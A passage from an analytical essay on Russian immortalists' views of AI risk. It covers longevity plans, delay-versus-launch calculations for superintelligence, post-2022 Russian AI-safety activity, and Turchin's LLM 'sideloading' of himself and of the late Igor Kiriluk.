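| 1% | about 60 | 0.8 points | 0.5 points |
| 6% | early eighties | 4.8 points | 3 points |

Without the approximation, the 4.8 would be 5.1. The cuts are smaller in the last column because people lose less by missing a launch that would probably have killed them.

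If safety research removes two percentage points of risk a year, a person of 60 should want to wait and a person of 82 should want to launch, even if they agree about every fact. If the research stops making progress, both should want to launch immediately, because waiting would no longer reduce the risk. The calculation leaves out the extra year of ordinary life that waiting allows, which is small compared with centuries of life. It also assumes that only AI can cure ageing. An immortalist who can lower m in another way has less reason to hurry.

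### Medical AI as a way out

Batin and Turchin wrote the 2017 paper with Sergey Markov, an AI developer in Moscow, Alisa Zhila of IBM and David Denkenberger. They argue that AI can lengthen lives long before anyone builds a superintelligence. Their immediate aim is "longevity escape velocity", the biologist Aubrey de Grey's term for the point when life expectancy rises by more than a year every year.

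Batin and colleagues want to start with programs that are good at one kind of task. These would look for combinations of geroprotectors (drugs that slow ageing) and for biomarkers (measurements of how far a body has aged). Without biomarkers, a trial of an anti-ageing drug may have to run for decades, until enough participants have died. One company, Gero, had trained a neural network to estimate ageing from movements recorded by wearable devices. Later, human-level AI would serve as a personal doctor that adjusted a patient's drugs every day, and a superintelligence could replace ageing bodies with artificial ones or move minds into computers.

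In support of this they compare a person's risk of dying, which doubles about every seven years, with AI's achievements, which by one estimate were doubling every year. The comparison is weak because doubling AI's achievements, in speech recognition for example, doesn't halve anyone's risk of dying. They also acknowledge that medicine is slow to adopt AI. By their own account, a computer program could diagnose some illnesses better than doctors by 1979, yet nearly forty years later most medical software still followed very simple rules.

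Batin and Turchin also suggest that medical AI would be a safer start for a superintelligence than military AI, because medical AI is meant to keep people alive and an AI may inherit its makers' values. Medical work would also lead to brain implants, and people with implants could join a self-improving network, the "Upgrade Net", that would watch for dangerous AI elsewhere. In the preprint they write that a medical superintelligence "could be safer", but in the abstract published in the journal *Informatica* they call it "intrinsically safer".

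The stronger wording goes further than their argument. They acknowledge that medical AI might be under looser control than military AI and might improve itself explosively, or might lead to AI modelled on the brain, which Bostrom considers dangerous. Yampolskiy's cancer example shows that a good purpose doesn't guarantee a safe goal. Part of the argument also requires exceptions to the rule that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, a rule Batin and Turchin had relied on in *Futurology*.

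The Upgrade Net revives the 2012 idea of merging people into one intelligence, but now lets each person choose how much independence to keep. By 2019 Turchin had doubts about the idea. He wrote that he wouldn't consider merging with others a form of immortality, because he didn't want to combine with minds he might not like.

### Buying time with an old drug

Turchin, Milova and colleagues (2018), in *Fighting Aging as an Effective Altruism Cause*, looked for the cheapest way to keep more people alive until a cure for ageing arrives. They chose metformin, a common diabetes drug. An analysis of earlier studies had found that diabetics who took it had a death rate 7 per cent lower than people without diabetes. Researchers had designed a trial, TAME, to test whether the drug slows ageing in general. It would cost about 60 million dollars, and drug companies had little reason to pay because nobody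 can patent an old medicine.

Turchin and colleagues estimate the value of the trial in four steps:

1. Five billion people are born around 2020. Half of them, 2.5 billion, are still alive in 2100, when a cure for ageing suddenly appears.
2. Metformin adds a year to the average life, which corresponds to a death rate about 10 per cent lower.
3. This means that 10 per cent more of that generation, or 250 million people, live to see the cure.
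4. Sixty million dollars divided by 250 million lives is 24 cents a life.

The third step is slightly wrong. If half of a generation would normally survive and the death rate falls by a tenth, the share that survives rises from 50 to about 54 per cent. That is about 180 million extra people, at 33 cents each. The paper also has conflicting figures. The abstract gives the drug's benefit as three years, but the model uses one year. A year's delay in starting the trial causes about 3 million deaths in one passage and almost 10 million in another.

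The larger problem is that the 24 cents covers the trial but not the pills. Turchin and colleagues put a lifetime's supply at 500 dollars. For five billion people that comes to 2.5 trillion dollars, or 10,000 dollars for each of the 250 million lives. The malaria nets they use for comparison save a life for about 1,500 dollars. Turchin and colleagues reply that the drug would pay for itself by postponing medical bills. The drug also has to work, and *A TAME Attempt to Slow Aging Part 5*, on the longevity website Lifespan.io, cites evidence that metformin probably does little for ageing adults who don't have diabetes.

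The model's most important assumption for the conflict over AI is that the date of the cure stays fixed, so in the model a campaigner against ageing does not need anyone to build AI sooner. Turchin and colleagues say that work on ageing should not replace work on existential risk, and describe both as preventing death, whether of a person or a civilisation. They also hope that elderly dictators might take up research on ageing instead of war.

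Turchin and colleagues also have a more practical argument for people who work on AI safety. Many of these people were in their twenties and assumed they would live to see powerful AI. But a theory of alignment may take decades, and their minds will age in that time. In 2018 Bostrom was 45, three years short of the average age at which physicists do their best work, according to a study the paper cites.

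They accept that the two causes can conflict over gene therapy, because cheaper methods of making viruses would also help terrorists. They prefer an ordinary chemical such as metformin partly because it doesn't carry this danger.

A drug that cut everyone's death rate by a tenth would change the trade-off only modestly. For the person in their early eighties, it would lower the death rate m from 6 to 5.4 per cent. A year's delay would then need to cut AI risk by 4.3 points, rather than 4.8, to be justified.

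### Four plans for one person

Turchin's 2019 plan for personal survival has the same structure as his plans against extinction and also requires preparing every plan at the same time. He models the structure on a nuclear reactor, which has ordinary control rods, then emergency rods, a containment building and finally an exclusion zone.

| Plan | For one person | For humanity |
|---|---|---|
| A | Slow ageing and stay alive until advanced AI arrives | Prevent the catastrophe |
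| B | Have the brain frozen | Survive in refuges |
| C | Leave data from which an AI could rebuild the person | Leave records for another civilisation |
| D | Hope that some form of immortality already exists | Try very improbable ideas |

The personal version may well have come first. An article on the website of the American think tank IEET described all four personal plans in August 2014, before Turchin ran his contest for the extinction roadmap. The article calls the plans the programme of the Longevity Party and reports that the party's supporters had shown the chart near the White House. If Turchin did start with the personal plans, he treated human extinction as a larger case of one person's death.

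Plan A begins with ordinary advice about smoking, exercise and seat belts. It continues through drugs and gene therapy to artificial bodies and finally mind uploading. Turchin includes uploading because accidents would eventually kill even people who didn't age, whereas a computer could store backup copies. He assumes a 90 per cent probability that, without a global catastrophe, the technologies for radical life extension will exist by 2100, which could be too late for someone who is already 60.

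Plan B is cryonics. By 2019 three facilities, two in the United States and one in Russia, had frozen only about 250 people. KrioRus charged 15,000 dollars to preserve a head. Turchin estimates that cryonics has around a 10 per cent chance of working for a given person.

Cryonics changes the trade-off because a death during the delay may not be final. If a frozen person has a 10 per cent chance of revival, only nine tenths of m counts as a loss. The cut that would justify a year's delay for the person in their early eighties falls from 4.8 to 4.3 points, as it did with metformin. Someone who gave cryonics a 50 per cent chance would accept a year's delay for a cut of 2.4 points. Immortalists who trust cryonics can therefore be much more patient than those who signed up with little hope. People who are already frozen have the most to gain from caution, because another year does them almost no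 harm if their liquid nitrogen is kept topped up, while a catastrophe would end their only chance of revival.

For Plan C, people collect data about themselves. Turchin recommends data that is unique, important to the person and useful for predicting their behaviour. He suggests spending one to three months writing memoirs, taking psychological tests, making drawings and filming conversations. He thinks this is the most realistic plan for people who are old and poor, because it costs almost nothing. Nobody knows whether a mind rebuilt from this data would be the same person or only a good imitation. Turchin would save as much as possible and leave that question to later science.

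Plan D rests mainly on an argument about a very large universe. In the "many worlds" interpretation of quantum mechanics, the world branches whenever an event has several possible outcomes, and each outcome happens in some branch. Whenever a person could die, someone just like them therefore survives in some branch. If the survivor counts as the same person, that person never experiences death. The same reasoning works without quantum mechanics if the universe is infinite and contains exact copies of everybody.

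Turchin raises most of the objections himself. The universe may not be infinite, and a distant copy may not be the same person. The share of branches with a survivor also keeps shrinking. Survival of this kind would probably leave a person old and ill forever, and it would do nothing for relatives in the other branches. He thinks it combines well with cryonics, because there should be many more branches in which doctors revive a frozen person than in which someone stays barely alive for centuries. *Classification of Approaches to Technological Resurrection*, by Turchin and Chernyakov, lists further ways to bring back the dead, none of them possible yet.

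All three serious plans end with a friendly superintelligence that repairs, revives or rebuilds the person. An immortalist who accepts this can't support a permanent ban on advanced AI, because it would block the final step of each plan. But a badly made AI would also defeat the plans, and would leave nobody to revive or rebuild under Plan B or C.

### Counting people who do not exist yet

So far the calculation has counted only one person's survival. Suppose the same person also values the lives of future generations, taken together, nine times as much as their own life. A catastrophe would then be ten times as bad, while their own death during a delay would be no worse. The person in their early eighties should then accept a year's delay for a 0.48-point cut in the risk of catastrophe, a tenth of the earlier figure.

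Bostrom made a much stronger form of this argument in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). If civilisation could last a billion years, a year's delay loses about a billionth of its future, while extinction loses all of it. Bostrom later summarised the paper as showing that even very long delays can be best if they make extinction less likely. Turchin and colleagues cite the same paper for the enormous loss that a small delay causes, which is real but far smaller than the loss from extinction.

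Even someone who cares only about future generations shouldn't delay AI forever, because another disaster could happen first. Rees's estimate of a 50 per cent risk this century is about 0.7 per cent a year. If all of that risk were extinction from causes other than AI, and a safe AI would remove it, a year's delay would be worthwhile only if it lowered AI risk, starting from 20 per cent, by more than about 0.55 percentage points. At Leslie's estimate of 30 per cent in five centuries, a reduction of about 0.06 points would be enough.

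*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) also weighs the danger of launching against the danger of waiting. Binder was surprised how easily an AI risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. People who care mainly about their own survival should accept even more risk. Binder warns that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. If a technique cuts the danger from 30 to 10 per cent, an impatient builder who would otherwise have waited might launch.

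### Bostrom's surgery

In 2026 Bostrom returned to the subject and considered only people who are already alive. He rejects the comparison of AI with Russian roulette and instead compares the choice to that of a patient deciding whether to have a risky operation for severe heart disease that will otherwise kill them. His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, because their risk of dying would stay at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching superintelligence then raises their life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone is below 97 per cent.

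The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the threshold would fall to 33 per cent. The average also doesn't show how the years are distributed. An AI that was certain to kill 97 people in every hundred and give the other three 1,400 years each would raise the average from 40 years to 42, but hardly anyone would approve of it. The 97 per cent threshold is based only on life expectancy under Bostrom's assumptions, which isn't enough to decide whether the gamble would be right.

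Bostrom's next model calculates when to launch by balancing the same quantities as the illustration above. He gives everyone a constant 2.5 per cent risk of dying each year, so people live another 40 years on average. Suppose the danger from AI starts at 20 per cent and safety work removes a tenth of it each year. The first year's work removes about two percentage points, which is almost exactly the reduction needed to justify a year's delay at that death rate, so his formula gives a best delay of only about eight months.

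But an annual death rate of 2.5 per cent is too high for the near future. At 170,000 deaths a day, fewer than 0.8 per cent of people now alive die in a year, because most are young and have decades left to live. In the model, 22 per cent of people now alive die within ten years, against roughly 8 per cent at current rates. With the lower rate, the same formula gives an optimal wait of about ten years instead of eight months. Bostrom's general point that waiting does harm still holds, but for moderate delays his basic model overstates that harm about threefold.

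He adds that giving less weight to the distant future usually lengthens the best delay, while a better life after superintelligence usually shortens it. People who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch, so giving priority to the worst off favours launching sooner. He also expects safety work to go fastest just after a capable system exists, when researchers can test the system itself. He therefore advises reaching the capability quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before using it fully ("swift to harbor, slow to berth").

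He lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Work might move to secret or military projects, faster chips might make later progress more sudden, or a temporary halt might become permanent. He says the analysis alone doesn't support any particular policy. He adds in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he had also planned to cover the effect on existential risk, but left it for later work that may never happen. The 2003 and 2026 papers don't contradict each other, because they count different people.

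In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström reads the 2026 paper as an argument for rushing, and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. He was 58 at the time, and said that the race towards superintelligence affected his own chances of reaching 65. A Swedish man of that age has roughly a 0.5 per cent chance of dying in a year. Even if he cared only about himself, he would gain from a year's delay that cut a 20 per cent risk from AI by more than about 0.4 percentage points.

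### Whether the immortalists would accept a pause

By 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares were calling for a worldwide ban on advanced AI. It is unclear whether Batin, Turchin or other Russian immortalists have taken a public position on pausing AI since 2023, or whether any of them have changed their minds. Turchin warned in 2019 against pursuing superhuman AI, which suggests some sympathy with a slowdown, but he also believes that every plan for survival eventually needs AI, which suggests he would want the slowdown to be temporary. Batin's views are harder to guess because he has said much less about the danger.

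In *Alex P's Shortform*, a series of short posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, Alex P reports from personal experience that people in the wider longevity movement are very excited about AI curing ageing and dismiss safety concerns. Alex P thinks real progress against ageing would make them more willing to slow AI down, because they would no longer see AI as their only hope.

In Bostrom's example, people become confident that medicine will reduce age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years, without superintelligence. They could then spend fifty years making AI safe, with a lower risk of death than ten years of waiting carries today. Metformin could not reduce decline nearly that much. A treatment that could would give immortalists a selfish reason to be patient, and Batin had been campaigning for research into such treatments since before he and Turchin wrote about AI.

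## Russian-language AI risk work since 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine and Kocherga closed, the Moscow rationalists no longer had a common meeting place. There are few records of what they did next. Volunteers continued to translate and teach online, and Mikhail Samin, who had printed the Harry Potter novel, began campaigning in English. Turchin had long advised people to leave data from which a future AI could rebuild them. He now tried to build a model of a person from such data himself, using an ordinary chatbot.

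### Translations and online groups

LessWrong.ru outlasted the club. Its *Сборщик RSS-лент* ("RSS feed collector"), a page that copies in new posts from the English site, was still running in November 2026. Because the copying is automatic, this shows only that somebody keeps the site online. Since 2023 the site has also published a Russian translation of the overview of catastrophic AI risks by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, which cites Yampolskiy's taxonomy.

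Some of the teaching moved to Telegram and video calls. In January 2025 members of two Russian-speaking groups presented their first AI safety projects at an online conference. The organisers shared the link in a chat called "Paperclip Minimisers". One of the groups had been reading about agent foundations, the theory of what it means for a system to have goals, and the other had been learning research skills.

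*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has an official Russian-language website under the title *Если кто-то его сделает, все умрут*. Its press kit includes biographies of Yudkowsky and Soares in Russian, but the endorsements are still in English. The kit lists no Russian publisher, and it is unclear whether a printed Russian edition exists. A volunteer who writes on LessWrong under a pseudonym has been translating the book's online supplement into Russian. The translator complained that the English sentences were too long and had split one of them into three.

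When the translator asked LessWrong's readers about making AI safety material for Russian speakers, several doubted it would find much of an audience. One had translated the Sequences into Slovak and said the result was "nothing". The few Slovaks who came to a meetup had found the community online and hadn't read the translation. Another reader thought anyone able to do useful research probably knew English already. The Moscow group, by contrast, had depended on translations from the start. Translations can also be useful to people who will never do research but might vote, write or teach. One commenter replied that even people with good English may prefer their own language when they aren't working.

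Machine translation has made it easier to read English texts without a volunteer, but it still makes mistakes that matter. The same translator criticised an AI company for a statement about a two-week pause in training, then found that the Russian version had misled them. The English described a pause that was already over, but the Russian read most naturally as saying that the pause had just begun.

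### Samin's campaign

Samin now runs two small nonprofits, the AI Governance and Safety Institute and the AI Safety and Governance Fund. He puts the chance that AI will "literally kill everyone on the planet" at 70 to 85 per cent. He wants governments to be able to stop anyone from building superhuman AI until people know how to do it safely, and he spends his time explaining this to policymakers and the public. In November 2022 he was more concerned with theory. In a post that month, he argued that nobody will solve alignment without agent foundations.

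Samin's estimate is high even among people who work on the subject. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in the field gave a median estimate of 25 per cent for the chance of human extinction or permanent loss of control before 2100. Samin sets no end date, which accounts for some of the difference but probably not most of it.

The AI Governance and Safety Institute tells visitors that an ordinary program consists of instructions that people wrote, whereas a modern AI system consists of trillions of numbers that computers found and nobody fully understands. That is a fair summary of the technical problem. The institute also says there is a consensus among the people building AI that it might cause extinction. Many of them do think so, but "consensus" is too strong, because some prominent researchers, such as Yann LeCun, have dismissed the danger for years.

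### Putting a person into a prompt

Turchin and Sitelew (2024) describe "sideloading" as a way to model a living person with a large language model, the kind of AI behind modern chatbots. Roman Sitelew had already made a chatbot of himself in 2020. The word comes from Greg Egan's novel *Zendegi*, in which a man who expects to die makes a model of himself to help bring up his son. Uploading would require a scan of the brain, but a sideload requires only a very long prompt, the text that a user gives the model to work from. In Turchin and Sitelew (2024), in *Sideloading*, the method goes roughly as follows:

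1. The person writes down at least 100 facts about themselves, and preferably 500, starting with those that best predict their behaviour. Age and native language come near the top. The name of a literature teacher comes much lower, and a forgotten phone number is useless.
2. They add a file of dated memories, which the model can search, and a file of chat logs, from which it can copy their style.
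3. They put a "prompt-loader" in front. This is a set of about 30 rules that anyone can reuse. It tells the model to reason before it answers, and to write out the character's thoughts, actions and surroundings as well as their words.
4. They question the model and correct it. If it gets a fact wrong, they add facts. If the tone is wrong, they add examples or a rule such as "be less rude".

The prompt also sets a scene, preferably an ordinary day when a close friend calls. When Turchin told the model that it had just come back from the dead, it behaved like a science fiction character.

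By summer 2024, Turchin's facts came to about 300,000 tokens (a token is a few letters) and his memories, mostly fifteen years of diaries, to 800,000. The models that imitated him best could take only 200,000 tokens, so he had to shorten the facts and leave out the diaries. Google's Gemini could take two million but was less intelligent and recalled less of its prompt. With a million tokens in the prompt, each answer could cost about a dollar.

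Another method is fine-tuning, or training the model further on the person's writing. Turchin and Sitelew prefer prompts because people can read them, edit them easily, and move them to a better model. *Guardian Angel*, an essay about personal AI assistants, argues that prompting a model without training it further won't fit it closely enough to one user, and that the model has to keep learning from that user. If so, longer prompts can improve a sideload but won't be enough to make it closely match the person.

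### How good the likeness is

Turchin scored his own sideload on four measures after about a month's work.

| Measure | Test | His estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Standard questions about school, friends and particular years | 70% correct |
| "Vibe", or personal style | His own verdict of "me" or "not me", and samples shown to two friends | 20% accurate |
| Brilliant insights | A request for an interesting tweet | Near zero |
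| Detail | Pages of memories written down, out of a possible 10,000 | 10% |

The figure of 10,000 pages is a guess based on the length of famous memoirs. Casanova's run to 3,700 pages and Saint-Simon's to 8,000, and neither man wrote down everything he remembered. Turchin had about 1,000 pages.

The score for facts makes the model look better than it is, because Turchin knew which questions to expect and had already written down many of the answers. The test therefore partly measures how well the model can look things up. A harder test would be to leave a year of his diary out of the prompt and ask the model what he did that year. When he asked it to predict new facts about him, the results were plausible but generic.

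The score for style depends on a few judges. Turchin found that his ability to tell "me" from "not me" soon weakened with use. He also noticed "chatification", in which a person picks up the chatbot's way of speaking, so a sideload might seem to improve because the person it copies has changed. Blind tests would avoid some of these problems. If a friend is shown ten pairs of answers, each with one real and one generated, and guesses at random, they will pick at least eight real ones only about 5 per cent of the time. Turchin and Sitelew cite an experiment of this kind with a model fine-tuned on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's writing. Experts on Dennett could tell his answers from the model's more often than chance, but ordinary readers couldn't.

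The model often made Turchin cruder and more aggressive than he is, apparently because of a stereotype of Russian men his age. It also produced false memories. An answer printed with the LessWrong version of *Sideloading* dates the start of his thinking about AI risk to the 1990s, which he says is false. The model could also connect facts faster than he could, and once traced his interest in transhumanism to events in kindergarten. He found the explanation logical, but it had never occurred to him.

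### What Turchin claims about survival

Turchin and Sitelew call sideloading "the only technology for immortality that actually works as of 2024", but in the same summary they write that a sideload is neither a copy of a person, nor an upload, nor digital immortality. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless "works" means only that people can already make a sideload and talk to it. Cryonics and treatments for ageing have not yet been shown to work even in that limited sense.

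They are much more modest about whether the person survives. They are almost certain that current sideloads have no inner experience like a human's. They think that if "it will be me" could be measured, a sideload would score lower than any other route to immortality except a clone. They suggest setting the question aside and treating a sideload as another stage of life, since adults have also lost most of their childhood memories. The comparison is weak because a child's brain grows into the adult's without a break, while a sideload can run when its original is still alive.

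Their more cautious claims are easier to accept. A sideload could look after someone's projects, help doctors check the memories of a revived cryonics patient, or give a future superintelligence a first draft of the person. This last use belongs to Plan C in Turchin's 2019 scheme for personal survival. In 2024 he became able to try out the data at once and see what was missing.

Turchin and Sitelew also propose using a sideload as the human-like core of an advanced AI, where it would judge the quality of the AI's work. An AI that shared a real person's values would be one way to avoid having to write values down. But a model that gets 20 per cent of someone's style right may also get their values wrong, and Yampolskiy had listed copying unvetted people among the mistakes that could make an AI dangerous.

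A sideload keeps running only as long as somebody maintains it. Turchin and Sitelew list 25 such projects. Of the 19 with closed code, they could confirm that only four were online and open to the public in September 2024. The Replika app had disconnected its model of Roman Mazurenko, a dead friend of its founder, and switched to offering AI girlfriends. The data for all six open-source projects had survived, which Turchin and Sitelew take as a reason to publish everything. However, their table shows no working app for any of the six, though people could try Turchin's sideload through ChatGPT.

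### A dead friend in a digital garden

Igor Kiriluk, a Moscow researcher, had been active among the transhumanists since 2003 and organised the city's first effective altruism meetup. He died suddenly on 3 September 2022, and KrioRus preserved his brain. In January 2026 a close friend of his dreamed that Kiriluk's sideload called to suggest celebrating his birthday, and Turchin started to build one. Turchin (2026) reports in *Recreation of EA pioneer Igor Kiriluk* that he had about 4,000 pages to work with, including private messages, scientific publications and material from Kiriluk's mother.

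This model is an agent, meaning it can act without being prompted. It restarts every half hour and decides what to do next. It lives in an imaginary paradise with a cat that his mother asked for, and friends write to it on Telegram. Turchin wrote instructions in plain language, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, wrote the software. According to Claude Code, each reply goes through about 25 steps. Claude plans the reply, Gemini writes it and Claude edits it, because Claude alone wrote too neatly and Gemini alone drifted out of character. The system costs 110 to 120 dollars a month and needs daily correction by hand.

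Memory has been difficult to get right. Early on, when someone told the model that an article of Kiriluk's had come out months before, its reply acknowledged this, but later replies again mentioned needing to finish the article. The program now keeps a separate list of corrected facts and reads it before anything else. Turchin says the model still often forgets things and keeps returning to Kiriluk's unfinished doctorate.

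Sergey Kamenev, the friend who had the dream, thought the model captured Kiriluk's style, slang and interests very well. Others reacted badly, mostly because of their views on consciousness or their Christian faith. Turchin and Sitelew define sideloading as something done during a person's life with that person's feedback. Kiriluk, the only person who could have corrected the model properly, is dead, so the model isn't a sideload by that definition.

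A reader on LessWrong compared such a model to Balzac, who could write about a weeping character while drinking coffee and thinking about his next sentence. A language model may have learned an even simpler way to produce the same words, with no feeling behind them. Turchin agreed that what a sideload writes about its emotions is no evidence that it has any. He thinks the human user supplies the feeling through empathy, much as patients transfer feelings to a psychoanalyst. That may explain why the model comforts some of Kiriluk's friends, but it is also a reason to doubt that any part of Kiriluk has survived in it.

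The same reader was uneasy that, in Claude Code's description, the mother treats the model as her son. Turchin answered that strong emotion was expected and not bad in itself. He has permission from the mother, who holds her son's digital rights, and believes that Kiriluk, as a committed transhumanist, would have agreed.

In 2024, a reader of the original article refused to be sideloaded and wouldn't accept consent that a sideload gave afterwards, because a model can easily be made to produce the right words. Turchin accepted that consent should depend on the conditions. To people who fear that a future AI will torture copies of them, he suggests "diluting" the pain by making many more happy copies, so that any given copy is less likely to be a suffering one. But adding happy copies wouldn't lessen the pain of the suffering one. The reader also doubted that most copies would be happy, since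 people treat chatbot characters as toys.

Turchin and Sitelew make the best argument against taking sideloads lightly, which is that people can't call a sideload "almost my copy" when it goes well and "just a computer program" when it goes wrong.

### Turchin's forecasts

It is unclear when Turchin now expects human-level AI, or how likely he thinks extinction is. After the 2015 contest he put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at about 50 per cent, and in 2018 he and Denkenberger used a survey that gave an even chance of human-level AI by 2061. The 2024 article contains one hint that he has moved to earlier dates. He writes that he should take seriously the possibility that he is an advanced chatbot that the real Turchin will make in five to ten years. This would require the models of 2029 to 2034 to be far better than the ones he was testing. But the remark is about simulation and doesn't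 mention human-level AI, so it can't replace the 2061 date.

In 2024 he advised people to write prompts too long for any model then available, because he expected progress to be fast enough that the next year's models could process them.

### Extinction in the Russian press

In September 2023 the popular-science site Hi-News published Lyubov Sokovikova's explanation of Yudkowsky's views, *Уничтожит ли нас искусственный интеллект* ("Will Artificial Intelligence Destroy Us"). Sokovikova (2023) began by saying that people don't usually discuss the subject seriously and that nothing shows neural networks can become conscious and remake the world, but Yudkowsky's argument has never depended on consciousness.

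By autumn 2026, outlets with very different politics were publishing on AI risk. On 28 October InoSMI, a state-owned site that translates the foreign press, published a Business Insider article about Nate Soares, who puts the chance that AI will destroy humanity above 50 per cent. The Russian headline describes this estimate as "calculated", though it is a personal judgement like Samin's. Radio Svoboda, an American-funded broadcaster whose site Russia blocks, carried Svetlana Prokopyeva's column *ИИ говорит "нет"* ("AI Says No") on the fear of superintelligence, prompted by OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra that September. Tatyana Shabaeva's essay *Предательство* ("Betrayal", 2026), on the political site APN, opens with a long quotation in favour of merging people with AI.

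These articles all start from foreign companies or thinkers, and they don't show how many Russians share the worry. The InoSMI translation suggests that a Russian outlet can report a high estimate of extinction risk without trouble. Organising people around that risk would probably be harder, since Batin found it virtually impossible to rally voters even against ageing.
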